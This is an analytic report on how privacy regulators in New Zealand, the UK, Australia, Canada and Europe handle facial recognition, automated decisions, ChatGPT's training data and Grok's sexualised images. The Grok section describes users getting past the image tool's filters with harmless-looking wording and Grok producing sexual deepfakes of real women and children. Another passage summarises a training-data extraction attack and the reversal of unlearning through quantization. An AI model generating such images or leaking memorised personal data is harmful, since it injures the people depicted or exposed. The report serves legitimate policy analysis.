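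Two of the nine misidentified shoppers had to leave the store. About half of all alerts led staff to approach someone, so roughly one approach in a hundred was to the wrong person.

Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that the system cut serious harmful behaviour by 16 percent. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that this came to about 100 incidents, including assaults and abuse, and that staff approaches accounted for around half of the effect. Foodstuffs now puts the number at about 115. That is four or five incidents prevented per store over seven months, with about two million face scans for each.

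In June 2025 Webster found that the trial had complied with the Act. The intrusion was high because the cameras captured everyone, but the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. The finding covered only this trial, and IAPP quoted the office's warning that the finding was "not a green light" for other retailers. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) also urged caution about the results. The software came from overseas and lacked training data on New Zealand's population, so the office could not be confident that the software treated Māori and Pacific people fairly.

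### Would the supermarkets pass the code's test?

Foodstuffs kept using the system after the trial, and the code has applied to it since 3 August 2026. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's own case.

The purpose is lawful, and the safeguards look solid. Foodstuffs has also raised the similarity score that triggers an alert from 90 to 93 percent, slightly above the 92.5 percent that Webster's office recommended. This should reduce false alarms, but the cameras will probably miss more people on the list.

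Necessity is the weakest part of the case. Foodstuffs defines its purpose as preventing repeated harm by previous offenders, then rejects extra guards, better store layouts and weapon detection because none of them can identify previous offenders as they come in. Hardly anything except facial recognition could meet that purpose. If the purpose were to make stores safer, more guards would be a serious alternative. According to Sagen, the inquiry report recorded that most people in the company's survey preferred more security staff in principle. The code has no rule on how broadly an organisation may define its purpose, so much depends on how strictly the commissioner reads that part of an assessment.

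Proportionality is easier to argue. Fewer assaults on staff and customers is a public benefit, which only has to outweigh the risk, while less shoplifting is mainly a private benefit and has to meet the higher standard. Foodstuffs relies on both, and its watchlist includes thieves as well as violent offenders. Based on the published numbers, a system limited to violence and abuse would probably meet the test. Including theft makes the system harder to justify, though the company can argue that theft often leads to violence. The company consulted two external Māori data specialists about the effects on Māori and was still talking to iwi (tribal) representatives when it wrote the assessment.

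The trial's design weakens the support for several of these judgements. Foodstuffs meant to compare the 25 stores with others that had no facial recognition, but the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators had to rely more on changes over time. Some of the 16 percent could therefore come from other changes in those months, such as staff paying more attention to security. The trial did not compare cameras with extra guards, so it could not show that cameras work better. It also could not settle the question of bias, because Foodstuffs did not record the ethnicity of the people its staff misidentified. Sagen's conclusion that continued use is unlawful goes further than the evidence, since a weak comparison makes the benefit uncertain but does not show that there is none. However, the organisation has to be able to show necessity, and this uncertainty makes that harder.

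Later figures suggest the effect may be shrinking. The evaluator estimates the system had prevented 369 serious incidents by the start of July 2026, a 13 percent reduction over the whole period. If 115 of them fell within the trial, the number prevented each month dropped from about 16 to about 12. Offenders may have learned to avoid the cameras or go elsewhere, though the higher threshold might also explain part of the drop.

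Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, has already cited the result in the proportionality assessment for its own trial in three Christchurch stores, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. But RNZ (2025) reported that six of the ten worst offenders across the company's stores were under 18, and the safeguards keep minors off the watchlist, so the system may well do less good there than it did in the North Island.

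### Britain, Australia and Ontario

Other regulators have written rules and advice for AI with quite different legal force.

| Instrument | Who it is for | Legal force | If an organisation ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's biometrics code | Most public and private organisations that use biometric software | Binding | Complaint, damages or a compliance notice |
| UK code on AI and automated decisions (in preparation) | Organisations under the UK GDPR that develop or use AI | Courts and the regulator must take it into account | No penalty for that alone, but it can count against the organisation in a data protection case |
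| Australia's disclosure duty, from 10 December 2026 | Companies and federal agencies under the Privacy Act | The duty binds, the guidance on it does not | Infringement notice and a penalty |
| Ontario's joint AI principles | Mainly public bodies | None of their own | Nothing, unless the conduct also breaks privacy or human rights law |

In Britain, regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to prepare a code on AI and automated decision-making, according to *Automated decision-making* by the law firm Burges Salmon. The ICO was still working on the code on 17 August, when Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advised companies to start assessing their systems without waiting for it. Once the ICO finishes, the government must put the code before Parliament, and either House can block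 it.

Draft guidance suggests what the code may contain. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had changed the rules on automated decisions. Under the draft, a lender that uses software to turn down an application would have to explain that particular decision rather than simply repeat its privacy notice, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. Human review is likely to be a difficult point. Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon* describes recruiters who claimed that a person checked the software's choices, although the check was often superficial, so applicants did not know that software was in effect rejecting them.

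Australia's Parliament wrote the main duty itself, in 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, an organisation must disclose in its privacy policy if it uses a computer program to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. The duty covers decisions made from that date, even if the system is older. For example, a rental agency that uses software to score applicants would have to list the kinds of personal information used in the score and the kinds of decisions that depend on it.

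The duty gives tenants little. They learn that a scoring program exists but not what their own score is, and HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that they get no general right to have a person review the decision. The agency doesn't have to publish source code either. The duty would still improve on current practice. In October 2025, the OAIC looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, and none had published a policy on it.

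The OAIC published its guidance on the disclosure duty on 30 September 2026. In its view, a "computer program" can be a spreadsheet with automated formulas, and an organisation can't avoid disclosure just by having a manager sign off on the result, because the duty depends on how much the manager relies on the program.

An organisation can face a penalty of up to A$66,000 for leaving required content out of its privacy policy, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm, according to *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026). The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) reviewed the policies of around 60 organisations this year and found problems in a significant proportion of them. On 3 December it announced its first infringement and compliance notices under the powers Parliament gave it in 2024 (OAIC, 2026). Small penalties that the regulator can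 issue itself may enforce this kind of duty better than large ones that only a court can impose.

In January 2026, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published joint principles calling for AI systems to be valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy, supportive of human rights, transparent and accountable. A hospital or ministry does not break any rule simply by ignoring them. If its system collects personal information unlawfully, the privacy commissioner can order it to stop, and a person who suffers discrimination can go to the province's human rights tribunal, but neither remedy depends on the principles. The principles are useful because a public body can plan for both regulators with one document. They will mostly influence organisations that were already trying to comply.

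### Do regulators make law without a legislature?

Businesses and lawyers sometimes object that codes and guidance amount to legislation that nobody voted for. The same office writes the rule, investigates the breach and, in Australia, can issue the penalty. Companies tend to comply because a court case costs far more than adding a paragraph to a website, so a regulator's reading of the law can stand for years without a judge considering it. Companies may start to comply before there is a rule, as Arnold & Porter's advice about the unfinished UK code shows.

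The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) asked the OAIC to narrow the term "computer program" to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously or on behalf of humans". The OAIC kept the broad reading. Parliament had written "computer program" without mentioning AI or autonomy, and a spreadsheet with formulas is a computer program in any ordinary sense. Narrowing the term would have brought the OAIC closer to making law than keeping the broad reading did.

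The objection is even weaker for codes. New Zealand's Parliament gave the commissioner the power to issue them, required him to consult and can disallow the result. He can't use a code to give himself the power to impose new fines. A stronger complaint is that the power is too broad. Parliament never voted on whether employers may use software to read emotions, and a commissioner with other views could loosen the rule. But Parliament could overrule him in either case, and legislatures routinely leave technical detail to regulators because they don't have time to update a statute for each new kind of camera.

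Parliament scrutinises guidance less closely than it does codes. The usual defence is that guidance isn't binding and a court can reject the regulator's reading. The retailer Bunnings challenged Australia's regulator over facial recognition in this way. A regulator also has to interpret the law to enforce it, and companies are better off knowing its interpretation before they are penalised. These arguments are convincing when the guidance explains words in a statute, but less so for details that no statute contains, such as the 92.5 percent threshold in the Foodstuffs inquiry. That figure began as a recommendation to one company about one product, and other retailers now have good reason to treat it as the minimum.

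A company's customers also have an interest in how a regulator reads the law. Foodstuffs had no reason to challenge a finding that it had complied, so no court reviewed Webster's view that the safeguards were good enough. A shopper who thinks he was too lenient has to bring her own case, as one woman did in December 2024 after staff at a Rotorua supermarket wrongly made her leave.

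## Can privacy law reach the data inside a language model?

The cameras in the Foodstuffs trial deleted almost every face within a minute, so most shoppers who objected had nothing left to erase. Erasing a person's data from a large language model is harder. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text, much of it by or about people who never dealt with the company, and afterwards nobody can identify the part of the model that came from any one person. Privacy authorities have to decide whether laws written for files and databases apply to such a model and, if so, what a company can realistically do to comply.

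### The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT

In April 2023, shortly after Italy's privacy authority temporarily halted ChatGPT there, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada received a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. The next month the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, closed that complaint and opened a wider investigation with the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four published their joint findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026).

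The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation began. It excluded later models, image and video tools, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so it dealt mostly with the underlying models.

The offices relied on OpenAI's written submissions, interviews with its staff, and their own tests of ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024. They asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but the company refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Most of what they knew about the training data and the safeguards therefore came from OpenAI.

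### What the offices found

More than 99 percent of the text used in pre-training, the stage at which the models learn language in general, came from publicly accessible web pages, and the rest came from licensed sources such as news publishers. The web pages included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health, politics and children, and about each other. OpenAI had removed some kinds of websites, such as pornography, but had done little to remove personal details from the pages it kept. The offices accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than that purpose justified.

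OpenAI argued that it had implied consent because people had posted the information publicly. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices rejected this argument for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under their guidelines, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive or if people wouldn't expect the use, and hardly anyone who posted on a forum before ChatGPT existed could have expected their posts to be used to train it. Canadian privacy statutes exempt "publicly available" information from consent, but they define the term narrowly, to cover sources such as directories and registries, which excludes most of the open web.

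The offices were less critical of OpenAI's use of its users' own chats. They considered training on a small subset of the chats necessary and proportionate, since OpenAI separated them from accounts and filtered out some identifiers. However, the same three offices thought OpenAI should have asked for express consent, because many users didn't realise that a human trainer might read their conversations.

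OpenAI had tested the models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, where between 20 and 50 percent of answers were wrong, but it had never measured how often they were wrong about people. In one of the offices' tests, ChatGPT said an academic had been involved in a research project that the person had no part in, and repeated the claim when asked to confirm it. The warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes was in small grey type at the bottom of the page.

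Individuals could do little about any of this. Users could download their account data, but some of it came in a technical format that most people can't read. When people asked what the training data contained about them, OpenAI disclosed that information only if it could tie it to them uniquely, for example through an email address. Otherwise it told them only whether their name appeared.

The offices also found a general lack of accountability, since OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information. They cited a co-founder's account of the launch, in which the company's biggest worry was that the model made things up, but it went ahead because the model seemed somewhat more factual than its rivals. OpenAI objected to the use of this remark. The remark is fair evidence that the company knew the model made things up, though it is not much help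 in deciding what privacy law required.

### Why the outcomes differed

All four offices agreed on the facts and on most of the breaches. They disagreed on whether OpenAI's later changes had fixed the problem, mainly because their statutes treat consent differently.

| Office | What its law requires for consent to training on web data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Consent can be implied if the information isn't sensitive and people would reasonably expect the use | All issues conditionally resolved |
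| British Columbia and Alberta | The person must have given the information to the company voluntarily for that purpose, or had notice and a chance to refuse | Consent unresolved |
| Quebec | The company should collect from the person directly, or make sure the person agreed to collection from someone else | Purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved; consent and retention unresolved; no finding on openness or accuracy |

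The federal office concluded that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models. It reasoned that the new safeguards had cut the amount of personal information in training, and that people now know roughly how AI models learn. It acknowledged that the training data would still include information about some private individuals, and that other people may have posted some of it without those individuals' knowledge.

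This stretches the idea of consent a long way, because a woman who has never seen a post about her can't have agreed to its use. In effect, the federal office weighed the benefits of the models against the remaining risk to privacy. European law lets a company justify its use of data explicitly on that basis, but the Canadian federal act is built around consent, so the office had to do the weighing as part of its analysis of consent.

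The British Columbia and Alberta statutes are stricter about consent. They list the circumstances in which a person is deemed to have consented, and neither public awareness nor good safeguards is among them. Someone who posts on a forum gives the post to the forum, not to OpenAI. The two offices concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it. Taken at face value, that conclusion makes it very hard to train a large model on the open web lawfully in either province. But the offices declined to rule on newer models. Although both can issue binding orders, they only joined the other offices in recommending changes and monitoring them.

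In Quebec, OpenAI also argued that its training fell under an exception for journalistic, historical and genealogical material. The Commission d'accès à l'information accepted that this might cover data licensed from news publishers, but not the rest of the training data. It reasoned that answering individual questions by predicting words involves no editorial judgement and doesn't inform a community about issues it cares about. The commission made no finding on accuracy because Quebec's accuracy duty applies when a company uses information to make a decision about someone, and it had no evidence that OpenAI had done so.

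### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI disputed the findings and said it had complied in most respects. Some of its objections were weak, such as its argument that Canadian law could not apply to anything it did before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, because it had no office or staff in the country. The offices replied that OpenAI had trained the models partly on Canadians' information and still used those datasets.

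OpenAI's argument about necessity was much stronger. It said that a model needs informal conversation to learn how people actually talk, and that nobody could yet build a highly capable model without personal information. It pointed to a Google model trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect the result. That model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The offices answered that OpenAI's own new filter showed that less intrusive methods would have been available. But the filter's existence in 2025 doesn't show that OpenAI could have built it at a similar cost before 2022. The offices would have had a stronger case if they had argued that OpenAI could have left out more forums and social media and accepted a somewhat weaker model.

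OpenAI also said there was no concrete evidence that ChatGPT systematically gave out false information about people. The offices had a few examples but had not measured how often ChatGPT did this. OpenAI was best placed to measure it, but hadn't done so before launch.

### What OpenAI changed and promised

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made most of its changes by the time it replied to the offices' preliminary findings. It had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. It had built a tool that finds and masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training, and used it throughout the development of its current models. ChatGPT could now search the web and link to its sources, and OpenAI published tests of how accurate its models are about people. It had also adopted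 a formal retention policy, improved its replies to access requests, and found a way to block a single false detail about a public figure without blocking everything about them.

In published results from a test of questions about notable people, not private individuals, OpenAI's models answered between 15.5 and 70 percent correctly without web search. On newer tests, a version of GPT-5 had error rates between 0.7 and 3.7 percent. The tests measure different things, so the gap between the results doesn't show how much the models improved.

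OpenAI then made seven further commitments, with deadlines running from 6 May 2026.

| Commitment | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and promote a blog post for Canadians on its privacy practices | 6 May | Published |
| Explain more fully, in plain language, where training data comes from | 6 August | Apparently met by late July |
| Tell signed-out users, before their first prompt, that OpenAI may review chats and train on them, and advise them not to share sensitive information | 6 August | No public confirmation |
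| Make data exports easier to read and explain how to challenge them | 6 November | No public confirmation |
| Report to the offices on controls over retired datasets | 6 November | No public confirmation |
| Test a safeguard that refuses requests for the names and birth dates of public figures' minor relatives | 6 November | No public confirmation |
| Send the offices quarterly progress reports | Until all commitments are met | No public confirmation |

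In *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, a Canadian Press story published by Narcity, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the blog post. The evidence for the second commitment is OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. The April 2025 version mentioned only freely accessible internet content. In the newer version, OpenAI says it may train on what readers post in a public forum or blog. OpenAI has also removed a sentence saying it did not intentionally collect personal information for training, but it still calls such information incidental, a description the offices had rejected.

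The other commitments may well have been met, but the public can't easily check because the progress reports go to the regulators. The promise about public figures' children is only to test a safeguard, not to adopt it.

The commitments also fall short of the original recommendations. The offices had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, including social media and forums. They had also asked it to "untrain" its models on data it had collected without consent, or show why it couldn't. OpenAI still uses public forums, now with a filter, and said that untraining isn't currently feasible.

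### Why a model can't simply delete a fact

Deleting someone from a database means finding and removing their record, which leaves everyone else's unchanged. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which together determine which word is likely to come next, and it has no such records.

Training sets the weights in a long series of small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, measures how badly the current weights predict it, and adjusts them slightly:

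new weights = old weights − η × g

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. One person's forum post affects g in one step, or in a few steps if copies of the post appear elsewhere.

OpenAI told the offices that it keeps no record of which text changed which weights. Even if it had saved the adjustment made for the post, reversing it wouldn't fully remove the post's effect, because every later training step started from the changed weights and would have come out slightly differently without the post. The only exact way to remove the post is to go back to a point before the model saw it and repeat all the later training without it.

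### One deletion request

Suppose Dana, a nurse in Winnipeg, wrote about her depression on a public forum in 2015 under her full name and email address. Years later, a former neighbour falsely claimed on a blog that Dana had lost a job for stealing. Dana asks OpenAI to delete both.

Before OpenAI acts on Dana's request, it has to be satisfied that the information is about her. Her email address is probably enough for the forum post. The blog gives only her name, and if dozens of people share it, OpenAI may decide that it can't verify the request and leave the claim alone. The offices criticized this gap because OpenAI had collected the information without a lawful basis and then put the burden of proof on the person. But a company that relied on a name alone would sometimes delete or disclose information about someone else with the same name.

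If Dana gets past that stage, OpenAI can filter her details out of future training data. Its general filter may already do much of this. OpenAI reported that the filter catches 98 to 99 percent of identifiers in a public test set of artificial examples, after some training on part of that set. Missing even 1 or 2 percent would leave a great many names across a large part of the internet. The filter also masks Dana's name but not her story, so a colleague could still recognise her if the post mentions her ward, her street and an unusual treatment. OpenAI also keeps the unfiltered original, and none of this changes the model people are using today.

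Blocking works on the current model. OpenAI adds Dana's name to a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about her or printing her name. This is probably the most useful remedy for her, because the harm comes mainly from what other people can find out. However, it can block answers about other people with the same name, and OpenAI has to keep her name on file to block it. Blocking also depends on software that OpenAI runs around the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer publishes) can run it without such a filter.

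Web search is more useful for correction than for deletion. When someone asks about a person who has requested a correction, OpenAI can prompt the model to look up current sources instead of relying on what it learned in training. This works for a politician whose job has changed. But if someone asks about Dana, the model may find the neighbour's blog and repeat the claim with a link to it. In the offices' tests, GPT-4 with web browsing disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it.

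Researchers have also developed unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. A common approach is to train the model a little further so that it gets worse at predicting the unwanted text, while checking that it stays good at everything else. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped producing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports that, after unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability, models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. The figure rose to 83 percent when the weights were stored at lower precision, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Dana would have little reason to rely on a deletion that can be largely reversed this way.

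Retraining without Dana's post is the only one of these remedies that definitely removes its influence on the weights, provided the developer finds every copy. No company will retrain a large model for each request, because that takes an enormous amount of computing. But developers regularly train new models, so they can leave her post out of the next one and use blocking until then.

Retiring a model takes it out of use, along with whatever it had learned about Dana. The raw data can still be used to train its successor, so retirement helps her only if OpenAI also filters that data. OpenAI told the offices that it had done both, and that it hadn't built its current models from the old ones.

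### Does a model contain personal data?

All this assumes that Dana's claim covers the model itself, as well as the company's data files and ChatGPT's answers. The Canadian offices could largely avoid that question because OpenAI admitted to handling personal information in its training data and outputs, but European regulators have addressed it directly.

The European Data Protection Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024* on 17 December 2024 at the request of Ireland's privacy authority. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators should judge each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by asking it questions, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the means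 that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. A developer can support a claim of anonymity with evidence such as how it chose and filtered its sources, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attempts to extract data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the contrary view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores no personal data at all. According to the paper, a model breaks text into fragments of words and stores mathematical relationships between them, so no part of its weights is information about a particular person. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and Dana's rights apply to what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. OpenAI takes a similar line, saying that its models do not keep copies of their training data and describing them as "learning machines,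 not databases".

This view fits most of what a model learns. If ChatGPT generates the statement that a nurse called Dana lives in Winnipeg, it may only be combining common patterns, and the statement may be true by luck. The view also spares a hospital that runs a model on its own computers from answering deletion requests about weights it can't read.

Language models memorise some of their training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to print passages from its training data instead, some of them containing real people's contact details. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word. It is hard to see how a model could reproduce someone's email address and phone number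 unless its weights held that information in some form, even if nobody can point to where.

I think the Board has the stronger argument, but its test has an odd result. Models memorise text unevenly, and most often when it appears many times in the training data, so a model may have memorised a celebrity's birthday and nothing recoverable about Dana. Because the Board's test applies to anyone in the training data, that birthday is enough to make the whole model non-anonymous. ChatGPT's models would probably fail the test, since OpenAI accepts that answers sometimes include personal information about people who appear often on the public internet.

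### Legitimate interests and unlawful training

If a model contains personal data, or if a developer used personal data to build it, the developer needs a legal ground under the GDPR. Asking everyone on the internet for consent is impossible, so AI companies generally rely on "legitimate interests". The Board accepted that this ground can justify training, subject to the usual three steps:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify.
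- The processing must be necessary, so a developer that could reach the same goal with less personal data has to do so.
- People's rights and interests must not override the developer's interest.

The last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. In Dana's case, a regulator would look at whether her post was public, what kind of site it was on, and whether she knew it was still online. Safeguards can tip the balance in the developer's favour. The Board's examples include masking names, leaving out risky sources, respecting websites' requests not to be scraped, and letting people object before training starts. The Canadian offices cited the Board's opinion when they recommended that OpenAI stop collecting from social media and forums.

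Dana's post is also about her health. The GDPR prohibits using health data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The Board largely set this issue aside, although anyone who scrapes the open web will collect a lot of health data.

The Board then considered what happens when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the developer uses it, the regulator has to decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. If another organisation uses it, that organisation should make appropriate checks first. For example, a city housing department that builds its ranking tool on someone else's model would look at where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies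 to its operation, and the earlier breach doesn't make that operation unlawful.

In any of these situations the regulator can still punish the original breach by fining the developer, restricting the processing or ordering the deletion of the unlawful data. Where proportionate, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself. The risk of losing a model gives developers a strong reason to filter their data beforehand. The anonymity rule somewhat weakens this incentive, since a company could scrape data unlawfully, anonymise the model and keep using it after paying a fine.

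### Findings about retired models

The Canadian findings came three years after the complaint. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 less than two years into the investigation and GPT-4 at about the two-year mark, so neither model was running ChatGPT when the company answered the offices' preliminary findings in September 2025. By May 2026 it had released GPT-5.5, which the offices had not tested. An order to delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have achieved very little by then.

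The investigation probably still helped to change OpenAI's practices. The company built its filter, wrote its retention policy and began to publish accuracy tests while the offices were asking about these things, though it might have done some of this anyway because of pressure from European regulators. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Dufresne (2026) said he expected the findings to influence the design of other AI products, and also called for updated privacy laws.

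The delay also changed the legal result, because one of the federal office's reasons for accepting implied consent was that people had become used to AI models since 2022 and were now more likely to expect companies to train on what they post. They had become used to it largely because OpenAI and its competitors had gone ahead without asking. If expectations can shift like this during an investigation, a company that moves quickly may have made its practice acceptable by the time the regulator rules.

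## How did regulators respond to Grok's sexualised images?

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing sexualised pictures of real people at the turn of 2026, and regulators responded much faster than they had to ChatGPT. Several offices opened cases within weeks, and Canada's privacy commissioner published findings in under five months. Most of the other cases were still open in early December, including those of the regulators that can impose the largest fines.

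### What happened

People can use Grok through its own app and website, through a chatbot inside the social network X, or by tagging the @Grok account in a conversation on X. The account replies in the same thread, where every reader can see any picture it makes. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Within days, users were getting Grok to undress women and children in pictures, often with harmless-looking words that its filters missed. This description comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the main public record of the case.

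The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press estimates were about 1.8 million. AI Forensics, another non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2 percent showed someone who looked 18 or younger.

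The Canadian office took no position on the total number of images, and the companies did little to help establish it. X Corp., which runs X, said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made in its own app.

### Who opened a case

Investigations were under way in at least eight countries by late February, according to *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026). These are some of the main ones.

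| Office | First formal step in 2026 | Legal basis | Outcome | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 12 January, investigation of X | Online Safety Act 2023 | X fixed a gap in its age checks | Open, now limited to illegal content |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January, complaints against X Corp. and xAI | Federal private-sector privacy act | Found on 11 June that both companies broke the act | Unresolved, with monitoring |
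| Brazil's privacy authority, with federal prosecutors and the consumer secretariat | 20 January, joint recommendation to X | Data protection, consumer and child protection law | Order on 11 February, with a threat of daily fines | No fine announced |
| South Korea's privacy authority | January, preliminary review | Privacy law | No published result | No formal case announced |
| European Commission | By early February, investigation of X | Digital Services Act | No decision | Open |
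| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | 3 February, investigations of X and xAI | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | No findings | No decision announced |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 17 February, inquiry into X | GDPR | No findings | No decision announced |

In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns whether X did enough to keep illegal images off its service. The ICO (2026) is investigating whether X and xAI used people's photographs lawfully and built proper safeguards into Grok. The ICO had contacted both companies by 7 January, almost four weeks before it opened formal investigations.

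Ireland's Data Protection Commission acts for the whole EU because X's European company is based in Ireland. The commission is examining X's legal ground for processing the images, its safeguards, and whether it assessed the risks beforehand (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It had already opened a separate inquiry into training Grok on public posts (Data Protection Commission, 2025), a practice it had earlier challenged in court.

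Lee (2026) reported in *Grok under South Korean scrutiny after reports of sexually exploitative AI images* that the South Korean authority had begun its review by 26 January. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok entirely that month, according to TRT World's *Brazil orders X to block Grok's sexualised deepfakes immediately*.

### Why a fake picture counts as personal information

Privacy law covers information about identifiable people. In Canada, Commissioner Philippe Dufresne's office concluded that a deepfake that appears to be about a particular person is that person's information, even if what it shows is false. The office rejected an argument a company could make, that a fake nude picture of an identifiable woman contains no information about her because the body isn't hers. A few weeks earlier, it had taken much the same approach to ChatGPT's false statements about people.

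The office required express consent for the same reasons as in the ChatGPT case, and also because the images could do serious harm. Someone who posts a holiday photo doesn't expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image, and she could lose a job or be blackmailed because of it.

X Corp. and xAI admitted that they had no process for getting consent, but said they didn't need one. They argued that the user who types the prompt is the one who collects and uses the information, for personal or artistic purposes. The office answered that the companies had built, hosted and commercially offered the tool, and that their own privacy policies describe them as collecting what users submit.

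X made a similar argument in Brazil, saying that @Grok was an account like any other. In a joint recommendation, Brazil's federal prosecutors, consumer secretariat and privacy authority (MPF, Senacon and ANPD) instead described X as a co-author of the images, because its own tool makes them. This is the better view because, unlike an ordinary user, xAI can change what the @Grok account is able to draw, as it did in January.

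The argument about responsibility has since reached the courts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI had sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Later in July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

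### The second Canadian finding

The office also found that the companies had broken the rule that, even with consent, a company may use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. It accepted that offering an image generator is a legitimate business, but not if the tool makes sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. It thought the companies could have built in strong safeguards before launch, at comparable cost and without losing the benefits of the tool.

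The companies' own risk assessments supported this finding. xAI replaced its image model in July 2025, but X Corp. didn't update its privacy assessment to cover the new model until March 2026. The updated version cited the December events as evidence that X's incident response worked. xAI never assessed the @Grok account separately, reasoning that it was only another way to reach an existing service. But @Grok published its pictures to everyone in the thread, and most of the reported abuse happened there. xAI had also rated the risk of Grok occasionally making sexual deepfakes as low.

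The finding about purpose is more useful than the one about consent. Requiring xAI to collect consent for sexual images of strangers would be a poor remedy, and no consent could make a sexual image of a child acceptable. The office also conceded that checking consent might be impractical on a service like X. The companies' main failure was releasing the tool without adequate safeguards, which is close to a product safety problem.

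Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, and his office has no power to issue orders. "I can't force them to do it," he said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

The companies disputed the findings but accepted the other recommendations. They agreed to annual audits by an outside firm, regular checks for images that get past the safeguards, and a formal process for spotting privacy problems in new image tools. They also promised quarterly reports with statistics. The six-month deadlines for some of this work fall around 11 December 2026. The office left the complaint unresolved because the companies had described their new safeguards without showing how well they worked.

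### Brazil's faster route

By 20 January, after complaints from politicians and the consumer group Idec, Brazil's authorities had formally demanded that X stop Grok from making sexualised images immediately and set up a procedure within 30 days for removing existing ones from the platform. IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* reports that they also asked for an impact assessment of Grok's synthetic images, and that the privacy authority opened its own proceeding under the data protection law. The demand took the form of a recommendation, which Idec compared to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". Idec wanted Brazil to suspend Grok.

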